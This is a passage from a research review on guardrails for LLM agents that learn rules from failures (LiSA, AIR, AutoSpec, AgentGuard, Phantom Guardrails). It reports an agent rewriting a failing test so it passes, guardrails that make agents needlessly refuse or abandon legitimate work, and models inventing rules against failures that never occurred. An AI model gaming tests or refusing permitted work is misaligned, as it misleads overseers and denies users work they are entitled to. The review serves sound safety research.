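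LiSA keeps every broad rule the model has written and regroups all of them at each update. It joins the closest rules first and stops when the average distance between groups exceeds 0.20. Here it joins A and B, but C's average distance from the pair is (0.30 + 0.16)/2 = 0.23, so C stays separate regardless of the order in which the rules arrived. LiSA then uses the most central rule in each group, word for word. It also rebuilds the local rules from all the reported cases.

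This only partly removes the dependence on order. The model writes broad rules from one day's reports at a time, so the rules still depend on which reports arrive together. The rules already in use also affect which mistakes the guardrail makes next.

Kim and colleagues did not compare rebuilding with appending. The closest evidence comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that summarise their experience as written lessons. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve. It still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of updates when it processed them all together, but its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle.

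They also tested different ways of updating the lessons on a longer series of puzzles:

| Method of updating | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

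Rewriting did the most damage, and even plain appending was better. AGrail's Analyzer rewrites checks whenever it revises or merges them. LiSA avoids most of this rewriting, because the model that writes new rules isn't given the old ones and merging never changes a rule's text. LiSA also keeps the original reports and gives the guardrail similar ones. The results favour LiSA's design, but they come from puzzles, which are very different from safety decisions, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

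LiSA needs little compute to rebuild its rules. Writing the broad rules takes an average of 427 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens per report (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 4 and 23 tokens per decision when spread over 100 later decisions. It doesn't call the model again for old reports, and regrouping the rules only requires arithmetic on their embeddings.

LiSA's performance depends on how good the model that writes the rules is. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in that role, LiSA averaged 0.962 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. With the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it averaged 0.915.

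LiSA also has to store every report, including any confidential details, but this makes a false report easier to undo. If someone deletes the report, the local rules that depend on it disappear at the next rebuild, although any broad rule based on it remains.

### Ten simulated days of reports

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ contain cases about whether sharing information is appropriate, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests to agents. For each privacy set, the guardrail handled 50 cases a day for ten days, and each evening LiSA received the right answers for the cases the guardrail got wrong. The AgentHarm test ran for five days with 60 cases a day. After each update, the researchers tested the guardrail on separate cases, 500 for each privacy set and 116 for AgentHarm.

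They compared LiSA with AGrail and with two memory systems that they adapted to the task. Synapse retrieves similar past cases without writing rules, and ReasoningBank writes broad rules but has no local rules or gate. To imitate unreliable users, they also reversed the right answer in a random 10% or 20% of reports. These are the average F1 scores on the last day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail:

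| Reports reversed | No memory | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

LiSA scored highest on all three sets, and did so again with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guardrail. AGrail was at some disadvantage because it was not designed to learn from corrections.

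ReasoningBank did much better than Synapse when all the reports were correct, but slightly worse when 20% were wrong. A broad rule applies the lesson of a report to many later cases, whether or not the report is correct.

With correct reports, removing LiSA's local rules lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959. The gate mattered much more when 20% of reports were wrong. LiSA scored 0.854 without a gate, 0.883 with a gate based on simple accuracy and 0.917 with one based on the Beta formula.

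This test uses random errors, which the gate handles best. Real users may repeat the same mistake or share the same preference, and five matching false reports could get a bad rule past the gate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to each other or systematically wrong.

In a comparison of accuracy and response time, larger guardrail models without a memory were more accurate but slower. LiSA made the small model more accurate than a larger model would have been at the same response time, because it added only a memory search and a somewhat longer prompt to each decision. AGrail was less accurate than a larger model would have been at the same response time, because working through its checklist took time and improved accuracy only a little.

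In a later comparison, Nguyen and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.78 for AGrail and 0.80 for LiSA, against 0.86 for VEPA, counting only cases that VEPA's rules covered. They also found that updates made 7.5% of AGrail's previously correct decisions wrong, and 8.5% of LiSA's.

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report how many rules their systems held over time. In LiSA's experiments, the model could write at most three broad rules a day, or 30 in ten days, before any merging. LiSA's results therefore come from a fairly small rule set compared with the 104 rules that the coding agents Zhang followed accumulated in 20 days.

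### Conflicts between sentences

Because these rules are in plain language, a model has to read both to judge whether two of them conflict, and a different model or prompt might give a different answer. LiSA stores opposite rules on purpose and relies on the guardrail to choose between them.

Two rules can have almost the same wording and still contradict each other. Adding "not" to "Employees are permitted to schedule leave during their final two weeks" reverses the rule but barely changes the sentence. A system that merges rules by similarity therefore has to check separately that they lead to the same decision. Searching by similarity can also miss a conflict, because the opposing rule may use different words and rank too low in the results.

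A model can look for conflicts in advance, and Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on workplace policies in *CLASH*. They planted 100 contradictions in a local government's policies, whose 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million possible pairs. For each clause, their system found others on related topics, including any that resembled an invented contradiction of it, which left about 31,000 pairs. A cheap model narrowed these to 490, and GPT-5.1 then read each remaining pair with its surrounding text.

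The system found 76 of the 100 contradictions and raised 5 false alarms. When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because an exception was in the next sentence, which it wasn't given. Two other models, given a whole document at once, found over 90% of the contradictions within it, but more than 86% of their reports were false alarms.

The choice of model and prompt also matters. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared several model and prompt combinations on ten privacy policies, and every genuine contradiction was missed by at least one combination.

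A rule set as small as LiSA's would be easy to review this way. Thirty rules make 435 pairs, and GPT-5.1 took 73 seconds to read the 490 pairs in the government test. But it wrongly cleared 16 of the 92 real contradictions that reached it, so even a review of every pair would probably miss some.

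## AIR, AutoSpec and AgentGuard: rules written after an agent fails

LiSA's rule set was small enough to review by hand, but its longest test covered only ten simulated days. Two other systems from 2026 finished their tests with even fewer rules. AIR had 6 to 11, and AgentGuard had 15. If rule sets stayed that small in long use, guardrails would avoid most of the trouble that XCON's maintainers had. A third system, AutoSpec, edits expert-written rules when they produce errors. All three systems assume that the failures they learn from really happened.

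### How AIR turns an incident into a rule

AIR responds after an agent has done something harmful. Its incident rules describe what damage to look for and how to repair it, and its guardrail rules describe which plans to block. People wrote the incident rules for the main experiments, but the agent writes the guardrail rules itself at the end of each incident.

*AIR* gives the example of a coding agent whose user wants a tidy project folder and a report on the system's configuration:

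1. The agent copies a system file that lists user accounts into a temporary folder in the project.
2. It used its Python tool for this, so it checks the incident rules for that tool. One describes a sensitive file in an unprotected folder. The agent inspects the folder and finds that the description fits.
3. Following the rule's instructions, the agent deletes the copy and looks for other exposed files. AIR then ends the task.
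4. The agent reviews its plan, the command it ran and the state of the folder. It then writes the guardrail rule mentioned earlier, against plans to copy files from system directories into user folders, and checks its later plans against it.

The harm in this incident came from exposing a sensitive file, but the new rule depends on where a file is stored. It would block copying a harmless system file, such as a list of time zones, and would miss a password file stored elsewhere. AIR treats the rule as narrow enough because the agent can still copy ordinary project files.

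AIR also learns only from harm that an incident rule describes, so someone has to anticipate that type of harm. Incident rules written by GPT-5 instead of people detected 85% to 96% of incidents, depending on the type of agent. Some were too narrow, such as a rule about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other dangerous objects. Others were too vague, such as one that warned only that a microwave could start a fire.

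### AIR's three-round test

The AIR paper tested whether the guardrail rules reduced incidents over time. It sampled 100 risky tasks for a coding agent, 100 for a simulated household robot and 50 for an agent that operates a web browser. The agents all ran on GPT-5 and began the first round with no guardrail rules. In the second and third rounds they repeated the same tasks, and AIR could add or revise a rule after any incident that still occurred.

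| Agent | Incidents, round 1 | Incidents, round 2 | Incidents, round 3 | Final guardrail rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 54 of 100 (54%) | 6 (6%) | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 67 of 100 (67%) | 5 (5%) | 2 (2%) | 11 |
| Browser | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 (2%) | 0 | 6 |

After round one produced the initial rules, the number of rules grew only in round two. It stayed the same in round three, even though the household agent still had two incidents.

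For the coding and household agents, this is about one rule for every six first-round incidents, so a typical rule covered several tasks. The browser agent had only eight first-round incidents and ended with six rules. Round two had a single incident, which can account for at most one of the six, so AIR wrote at least five rules for the first eight incidents. With so few incidents, there was little repetition for a general rule to cover.

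Every round used the same tasks, so a rule that AIR wrote after a task went wrong in round one only had to match that task in round two. The fall in incidents shows that AIR can stop repeats, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks the agent has never seen.

It also gives no evidence about false refusals, since every task was risky. A rule set that blocked everything would have scored perfectly from round two onwards. *AIR* does report a separate test with 50 safe household tasks, each a close match for a dangerous one, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. The test also included 35 safe browser tasks, of which the agent completed only 8, but no safe coding tasks. AIR flagged none of the 85 tasks as an incident. But that result concerns the incident rules, which look for damage after a step, and *AIR* doesn't report how many safe plans the generated guardrail rules blocked.

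More rules would also slow the agent down, because a model has to judge each one. With AIR, safe household tasks took 44% longer and safe browser tasks 40% longer. AIR limits the slowdown by checking only the incident rules for the tool the agent has just used. This would help the coding agent very little, since it does nearly all its work through the Python tool.

### How AutoSpec edits an expert's rules

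AutoSpec learns rules from traces, which are records of an agent's actions during a task. People label each trace safe or unsafe, for example by approving or rejecting an action. The rules are executable and consist of yes/no tests such as "makes a network call" or "reads credentials". Each type of agent has 16 to 24 of these tests. A trace counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any action in it.

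With so many tests to combine, trying every possible edit would take too long. AutoSpec narrows the choice with inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples. The positive examples are unsafe traces that the current rules missed, and the negative examples are safe traces that they blocked. Given a list of facts about each trace, the learning program searches for the simplest combination of facts that is true of every positive example and no negative one.

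Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule blocking every script that makes a network call. The rule wrongly blocks nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. The learning program identifies "uses a package manager" as what distinguishes these scripts, and AutoSpec adds it to the rule as an exception.

The rule also misses a script that steals credentials. The script reaches the network by starting a second program, so the test for network calls doesn't detect it. The learning program compares it with two of the false alarms:

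| Script | Network call | Reads credentials | Contacts an outside computer | Package manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed theft | no | yes | yes | no |
| False alarm | yes | no | no | yes |
| False alarm | yes | no | no | yes |

In the published example, the program selects "reads credentials and contacts an outside computer", and AutoSpec adds a second rule with those two conditions. Either condition alone would be simpler and would still separate these three scripts. A rule that blocked all contact with outside computers would severely disrupt ordinary work, but it is consistent with everything in the table. As with ripple-down rules, a few examples can show that cases differ without showing that the difference matters.

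AutoSpec therefore tests each possible edit on all the labelled traces. An edit can add or remove a condition, add an exception or add a whole rule, and AutoSpec can combine several edits to repair related mistakes. It picks the version with the highest F1 score, breaking ties by the share of refusals that were correct, then the number of mistakes left, then the number of rules. It adopts this version only if it beats the current one, and otherwise stops.

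AutoSpec can make a rule narrower or broader, but none of its four edits deletes one, so the number of rules can never fall. It considers size only to break ties. Ma and colleagues don't report how many rules it ended up with.

### What AutoSpec fixed and what it broke

In the two areas tested, the expert rules blocked too much of what coding agents did and missed most of the danger with household robots.

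| | False alarms | Missed unsafe traces | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
| Coding, after AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Household, expert rules | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Household, after AutoSpec | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The four false alarms in the household test are all regressions, because the expert rules had raised none. AutoSpec's adoption check allowed them because it uses the overall score, where 32 fewer misses outweighed four new false alarms. That may well be a good trade for a robot that could start a fire, but operators can't rely on the check to protect every decision that was already correct.

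These gains would probably be smaller on new tasks. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on traces that AutoSpec had not used. But the household expert rules caught 17 unsafe traces and missed 35, which accounts for all 52 unsafe traces in the household set. The final F1 scores for both areas are also identical to those from a run on the traces AutoSpec learned from.

In a separate, more informative test, AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the traces and applied them to the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for coding and 0.842 for household tasks. The coding rules blocked no safe traces but missed about 8% of the unsafe ones, while one in five refusals by the household rules blocked a safe trace. Even this test included no new kinds of failure, because the researchers split the traces at random. The coding traces may also have been unusually easy to separate, because GPT-5.1-Codex produced the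 safe ones with instructions to avoid triggering the security tests that the rules use.

The same adoption check failed in an experiment that replaced inductive logic programming with a simple statistical ranking of the tests. The resulting coding rules had no false alarms but missed 26 of 38 unsafe traces, whereas the original expert rules had missed only one. Each edit had improved the score on the traces used for learning, yet the finished rules were much worse than the expert's. A guardrail that checks new rules against a small or unrepresentative collection of past cases could deteriorate in the same way.

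### How AgentGuard reduces 461 failures to 15 guardrails

AgentGuard writes rules for a large batch of failures together. It used 461 failures by real coding agents on 282 tasks, all from a published collection. Each task in the collection has several steps and one trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

One example in *AgentGuard* starts with an agent that has to fix a bug without changing the tests. The agent instead rewrites the failing test so that it passes, and the bug remains. AgentGuard records what the agent did, the circumstances, the outcome, the evidence for it and the stage of the work. It then writes a rule with five parts:

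- When: the task calls for a fix to the program, and a test has revealed the bug.
- Do not: change the test to get past the failure.
- Unless: the user asked for a correction to the test.
- Instead: fix the program and run the test again.
- Apply at: changing the project and checking the result.

The "unless" part prevents some false refusals, because tests sometimes contain mistakes. The "instead" part gives the agent a way to continue, which a plain refusal doesn't.

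AgentGuard then goes through the rules repeatedly until nothing changes. It merges two rules as duplicates if they apply at the same stage, forbid the same action under compatible conditions and recommend the same alternative. The merged rule keeps the evidence from both.

A general rule may absorb a specific one only if this blocks no additional legitimate work. "Do not weaken a failing check unless the task includes changing it" could absorb the rule about tests, as long as the exception stays. "Never edit test files" is too broad to absorb it, because it would also stop an agent from writing new tests. ONCOCIN's checker could determine from a table whether one rule covered another, but here someone or something has to judge what counts as legitimate work.

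When two rules call for different responses to what looks like the same action, AgentGuard keeps them separate or makes their conditions more precise. For example, two of its final guardrails cover failed commands. Under one, the agent diagnoses the error, makes one correction and tries again. Under the other, it reports the failure if the tool doesn't support what it tried to do. These rules don't conflict as long as the agent can tell which situation it is in. AgentGuard can't prove that two rules will never apply together, whereas VEPA checks this for executable rules.

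Finally, AgentGuard discards any rule that lacks evidence from a real failure, can't be applied before the agent acts, offers no clear alternative or gets in the way of legitimate work. Fifteen guardrails remained, about one for every 31 failures. Each guardrail is a set of instructions with its own conditions, exceptions and steps, so it would probably count as several rules in XCON or AutoSpec. The agent reads only the guardrails relevant to its current work, which keeps the prompt short.

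### Fewer bad actions, more abandoned work

The AgentGuard evaluation ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 other tasks from the same collection. The agent attempted each task three times with the guardrails and three times without.

| Share of 300 runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Some abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
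| Finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The guardrails clearly helped overall. The fall in finished work from 49% to 42% could be due to chance, but chance does not explain the rise in needless refusals. Reviewers found that the guardrails prevented bad behaviour in 129 runs, but in 29 of those the agent also left legitimate work undone. In another 26 runs, it left legitimate work undone with no gain in safety. Often the agent was right to stop at the trap but then gave up on other parts of the job that were still safe.

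AgentGuard's rules are only advice in the agent's prompt, so they aren't strictly guardrails. In 33 of the 100 tasks, abnormal behaviour occurred both with and without the advice. The reviewers could see which runs included the advice. Every run used the same version of a single software project, so the rules might cause more or fewer needless refusals elsewhere.

### Do rule sets really stay small?

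| | AIR | AutoSpec | AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final size | 6 to 11 rules | not reported | 15 guardrails |
| Tasks or traces used | 250 tasks for three agents | 291 traces for two agents | 461 failures for learning, 100 tasks for testing |
| Rounds of learning | three, on the same tasks | up to five, on the same traces | one |
| New kinds of failure later on | no | no | no |
| False refusals by the new rules | not reported | 4 in the main household test | 19.3% of runs |

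The agent did not get new tools, a new policy or a new kind of attacker after learning began in any of these tests. Changes like these kept XCON growing, so its builders could not have predicted its eventual size by running the same orders through it three times.

AIR's final rule counts may reflect its test tasks more than its ability to generalise. The household tasks came from a benchmark with 10 types of hazard, and AIR ended with 11 rules. The browser tasks covered 7 types of risk, and it ended with 6. For coding, 9 rules were enough for tasks sampled from 25 types, which could mean that AIR found good general rules or that its rules were too broad. Only a test with safe coding tasks could distinguish the two. AIR reports that a really different kind of risk usually needed a new incident rule.

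A rule count can also level off because there is temporarily little new to learn from. Aggarwal and Ghalaty counted 18 rules in the Microsoft team's file by the end of the third week and no more in the fourth and final week, when the team recorded only two working sessions.

The longest record of this kind of growth comes from one person's coding agents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) followed a private collection of documents and scripts for six weeks. This is the record of 118 failures that Zhang summarised. The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up then cut them by 32%, but they grew by 27% within three weeks. As with XCON's rewrite, the clean-up removed a lot of clutter but did not change the process that produced it.

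During the period of fastest growth, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a size limit on the main rule file. The file shrank by almost half that day, but the total text did not, because rules moved into other files that the agents read when needed. Anyone checking only the main file would have thought the problem was solved. AgentGuard's rules could also grow unnoticed, because each of its 15 guardrails has its own detailed instructions.

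Some failures don't need a new rule, and identifying them can slow the growth of a rule set from the start. Of the 118 failures, 57 led only to a correction of the document or record concerned. If every failure had produced a new rule or automatic check, there would have been almost twice as many rules and checks.

Other systems limit growth by deciding, for each new failure, whether to add a rule or change an old one. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into groups by similarity. An attack unlike any existing group starts a new one. Otherwise the system calculates how much the attack would increase its group's entropy, a measure of how widely a total is spread over the group's members. If the increase is large, the attack gets its own rule within the group. If the increase is small, a model rewrites the closest existing rule and its exemptions, guided by similar harmless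 requests.

That calculation slows growth even when attacks keep changing. If a group has n attacks about equally close to its centre, its entropy is roughly log₂ n, so another such attack adds about log₂((n + 1)/n). This is 1 bit when n is 1, about 0.14 when n is 10 and about 0.014 when n is 100. An unusual attack adds even less, because the formula gives less weight to members far from the centre. With a fixed threshold, a large group would eventually stop gaining rules, and the model would keep rewriting its existing ones. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, rewriting was the most damaging way to update lessons.

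### Finding rules to retire

Merging rules shortens a rule set but doesn't remove rules that are no longer useful. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried to identify such rules by recreating five old failures. For each failure, the test used two copies of the files from just before the fix, with the fix added to only one. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, attempted the original task three times in each copy.

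The model completed four of the five tasks. In three of them, the failure didn't return even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent added a new set of instructions but didn't update the totals elsewhere in the documents. This happened in all three runs without an automatic check, and in neither of the two completed runs with one. The fifth rule couldn't be tested because the model declined the task. The old files contained dates that now looked imminent, which triggered an unrelated rule about urgent deadlines.

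Deleting three rules on this evidence would be risky. In one of the three tasks, the model never came close to running the dangerous command that the fix was meant to block. In another, a written rule against the same mistake remained in both copies. Three runs are also very few. A failure that still occurred in 30% of attempts would have a 34% chance (0.7³) of not appearing in any of them. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, a tester would need about 300 clean runs. The 30 runs with this model cost about $3.55, so 300 would cost about $35 per rule. That is affordable, but the runs still wouldn't show what happens when an attacker looks for the failure.

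Models seem to find it especially hard to notice that a rule no longer holds. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tested three models learning the rules of a changing business system. After one rule disappeared, each model changed the data that used to trigger it and saw that nothing happened. Each also read an up-to-date list of rules that didn't include it. All three still kept the old rule at full confidence. A missing rule produces only an empty field, rather than the surprising value that a model has to explain when a rule changes. It would be just as easy for a model to overlook that the email agent's limit on a retired bulk-mail tool is obsolete.

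Telling a model to keep the set small gives mixed results. *When Rules Learn* (2026), which concerns legal case search, instructed models to keep about six active rules. One small model kept an average of 37.8, while a larger one kept 5.8 but sometimes dropped a promising rule before testing it properly.

Automatic pruning works better when a system can measure each rule's success. *AEL* (2026) describes an agent that drops any rule that succeeds in fewer than 40% of its last ten uses. In five runs of 166 training rounds each, the agent never had more than 19 active rules. This method is hard to apply to guardrails, because when a guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have done any harm. A rule against a rare disaster may also go years without being used.

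A decision to retire a rule may be wrong, so it helps to be able to reverse it. In an example from *SkillCycle* (2026), the system switched off a rule against taking back a delivered object but kept the rule's text in an archive.

*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives people more control over each step. It describes a system at Google Cloud that corrects the output of a business agent, such as one that processes invoices, without changing the agent. An expert describes a mistake, and a model proposes a rule. Ordinary program code then checks that the rule applies to that case and looks for other past cases it would affect by accident. The model gets up to three attempts to narrow the rule, and no rule takes effect until the expert approves it. Before saving the rule, the system checks for duplicate names, clashing priorities and overlaps with existing rules,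 and it backs up the whole set. An expert can later disable a rule without deleting it. The plan is to build constantly needed corrections into the agent and retire their rules, but this step isn't automated yet. The system also doesn't track how well each rule performs or set expiry dates. Building a correction into the agent makes sense for invoices, where it saves repeated work, but retiring a safety rule would remove the outside check. If a later version of the agent then lost the correction, nothing would be left to stop the old failure.

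## The phantom guardrail experiment: rules against failures that never happened

AIR, AutoSpec and AgentGuard learn new rules from failures. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would propose rules even when nothing had failed. They showed the models records with no failures and asked which guardrails to add. They call a guardrail against a failure that never happened a phantom guardrail.

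In an ordinary log, a phantom rule looks much like a rule against a rare event, because neither has had anything to block. The researchers therefore built a small game in which code could determine whether a violation had happened.

### A game with an impossible violation

The board has 16 squares, in columns A to D and rows 1 to 4. Each recorded game has four moves, and each move has a label showing whether it was legal. The model sees 12 games and a menu of four guards:

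- P can repair a badly written move.
- Q can add notes to the agent's view of the board. (It has no effect on the results.)
- R can block a move off the board.
- S can block a "special-rule violation".

The model may choose any of the menu's options or none, and gives a one-sentence reason. The menu doesn't identify the special rule that S enforces. In the program, S blocks only illegal castling, a chess move that involves the king and a rook. The game generator produces only square names, so castling can't occur unless the researchers insert it by hand. A checker, also ordinary code, reads the record of every move and determines whether a violation occurred.

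Five models each made 12 proposals for each kind of game. The instructions called the records "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures, but also told the model to remove any unwarranted guard.

When the researchers inserted real castling violations, S was the only choice in all 60 runs. The test may have been too easy, because the records contained the word "CASTLE" and a reason for the violation. In a harder version, the violation looked like a normal move with an "illegal" label, and the menu no longer mentioned special rules. The choice was still S in all 60 runs.

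When the legal games had no noticeable pattern, no model chose S. In 54 runs the model chose no guards, and in the other six, all from one model, it chose only the harmless Q.

In the third kind of game, all the moves were also legal, but in three to five of the 12 games a square happened to come up more than once. With these games, 15 of 60 runs chose S. In one game the moves were C3, B2, B2 and B2. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote that repeats like this violated "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and every one of those moves was labeled "legal".

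GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 phantom guards, in 12 attempts. Qwen3.7 Max produced three, DeepSeek V4 Pro one, and the other two models none. The 25% average therefore combines one model that nearly always invented the rule with four that seldom or never did. The researchers later added three more models. Two never chose S for these games, and Qwen3.6 Flash chose it twice in 12 runs.

### Three conditions that had to coincide

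The researchers then changed one thing at a time. All the games in this table were legal.

| Games and instructions | Runs that chose S |
|---|---|
| Squares repeated by chance | 15 of 60 |
| Squares repeated on purpose, in 4 of 12 games | 13 of 60 |
| Three other patterns, in 4 of 12 games | 0 of 180 |
| Repeated squares, with a note that the rules are complete | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated squares, with neutral instructions | 0 of 60 |

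The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. Many board games forbid playing on an occupied square, and chess has a rule about repeated positions. The three other patterns (moves in a single column, along a diagonal and to the corners) don't suggest any well-known rule. Models chose the note-adding guard Q about equally often for all four patterns, which suggests they noticed the other three too.

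The model also had to be unsure whether it knew all the rules. In the fourth row, it got a note that the labels were complete and there were no hidden rules. The note didn't mention guards, which counts against the idea that the models were simply obeying it. GLM-5.1 still commented on the repeated squares, but now described them as poor strategy.

Finally, the instructions had to be worded as if something had failed. The neutral version called the records "logged games" and asked for whatever guards they warranted.

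These controls mainly explain the behavior of GLM-5.1, which went from 11 phantom guards in 12 runs to none. The other four models together went from 4 in 48 runs to none, which could be chance.

An operator could easily adopt neutral instructions, but a user's complaint already implies that something went wrong. The note saying that the rules are complete is harder to use honestly, because a guardrail's rules rarely cover everything.

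The evidence outside the board game is weak. Wang and colleagues also tried a security version, in which models chose defences against malicious instructions hidden in text from tools. The models first added defences in 59 of 60 runs where the researchers believed there was no attack, but some of the text did contain attacks, and some results appeared to come from the wrong tool. After the researchers fixed both problems, models added a defence in 12 of 60 runs when harmless text contained words like "password" and in 9 of 60 when it contained neutral words, a difference too small to mean anything. In another task, none of 40 runs added the guard when the failure hadn't occurred, while 20 of 40 added it after the researchers planted five real failures.

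### Three ways to accept a guard

A proposal does nothing until the system accepts it. Wang and colleagues next ran an add-only loop with four rounds. Each round, the model saw the games, the guards in force, their score and the verdict on its last proposal. The score was the share of games with no failure left. The researchers compared three acceptance rules:

| Accept a proposal if | Games | Runs with S after four rounds | Runs with both useful guards |
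|---|---|---|---|
| the score doesn't fall | all legal | 11 of 60 | none needed |
| the score rises | some real failures | 2 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| the checker confirms a failure that each guard would stop | some real failures | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The first rule accepted S whenever a model proposed it. The number of runs with S rose from 1 after the first round to 8, 10 and 11, even though the model was shown that the score was already 12 out of 12. One model wrote that it added S and R "preemptively".

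The loop's instructions didn't assume any failures, and a neutral instruction had prevented phantom guards in single proposals. Wang and colleagues think that being asked to add guards round after round created a similar pressure. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the loop's instructions. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each ended with S in 5 of 12 runs, although Flash had never chosen S when asked for a single proposal. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended with S once.

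The third rule required the model to cite a game for each guard, and the checker looked up that game. GLM-5.1 once cited a game with a repeated square as its reason for S. The checker found no castling in that game, so it rejected the guard.

### Why the score can't expose a useless guard

For a set of guards H, the score is:

score(H) = games with no failure left under H ÷ all games

A useless guard doesn't affect any game, so adding it to any set leaves the score unchanged. A rule that accepts any change that is "not worse" will therefore always let it through. A rule that requires a higher score rejects it when it is proposed alone, but not when it is proposed with a useful guard. In the games with real failures, the score was 8 out of 12 without guards, 12 with P and R, and still 12 with S added. In both runs that acquired S under the higher-score rule, all three guards were proposed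 together.

Testing each guard separately would have prevented that. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for coding and office agents that edit their own instructions and tools. It tests each small edit on two sets of tasks and accepts it only if the pass rate falls on neither and rises on at least one. It also groups failures by what an automatic checker rejected before asking the model for a fix. *Retrospective Harness Optimization* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the model's own preference between runs, so a model that reported a failure that never happened could also approve the fix.

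In the game, S did no harm because it blocked no legal moves. But GLM-5.1 treated S as a ban on repeated squares, and if it had written the condition itself, as AIR's agent does, instead of choosing from a menu, the rule would have blocked legal moves. The score would still have been 12 out of 12, because it counts only failures. Similarly, if an email agent properly sends a customer two messages in one afternoon, a model looking for failures might apply rules about spam and limit the agent to one message a day. Counting bad emails would not reveal that the limit blocks proper ones.

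The checks researchers developed for expert systems would help with only one of these. Given a list of possible moves, a program could report that S's condition can never be true. It would not flag a rule against repeated squares, because squares do repeat.

### How quickly useless rules add up

If a loop has probability q of acquiring the phantom guard in any round and never removes it, the probability of having it after k rounds is:

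1 − (1 − q)^k

To estimate q, the researchers counted only rounds that began without S. These were 60 first rounds, 59 second rounds, 52 third rounds and 50 fourth rounds, 221 in total. S entered in 11 of them, so q is 11/221, or about 0.05. After four rounds, the formula gives 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, close to the observed 11 in 60 (18%). After 20 rounds, it gives about 64%.

The longer projection assumes that q stays constant and that rounds are independent, but the data don't fit these assumptions well. The rate was 2%, 12%, 4% and 2% in rounds one to four, and it also varied between models. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each added S in 5 of 12 runs. If they continued at the same average rate, 93% of their runs would have it after 20 rounds, compared with 35% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the two Qwen models never added it, the average for all five models would be 44%, well below the projected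 64%.

The menu also limits the damage, because it contains only one phantom guard. A system that writes its own rules has no such limit. If 5% of its updates each added a new useless rule, it would have about one after 20 updates and 50 after 1,000. Even a little pruning would stop this growth. If a fraction q of updates added a useless rule and each update removed any given useless rule with probability r, the average number would level off at q/r, which is five when q is 5% and r is 1%.

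### Acceptance tests for real agents

The game's score doesn't vary by chance, but a real agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a useless change can appear to help. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) had small models repeatedly revise their own instructions for answering maths and science questions. In a version where no real improvement was available, a rule of keeping every change that scored higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On separate questions, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement.

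ZayxShawn's remedy compares the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. The test starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time only the new version succeeds, and by 0.5 each time only the old one does. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. A change that is no better has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted. That limit applies to each proposal, so 100 useless proposals could produce as many as five accepted changes on average.

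It is less clear that stricter tests produce better agents. In a preregistered study, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) confirmed that scores on the questions used for selection were inflated, by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. But neither of the two stricter acceptance rules they tested improved final accuracy over keeping whatever scored higher. They also failed to reproduce the decline in accuracy that ZayxShawn had reported. These results concern accuracy, which a harmless but useless rule wouldn't lower, so a strict test might still keep a rule set shorter.

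A strict score-based test has a serious drawback for safety rules. A rule against a rare leak might never win eight comparisons, because most test tasks involve no leak. Requiring a confirmed failure avoids this problem, since one real leak meets that requirement.

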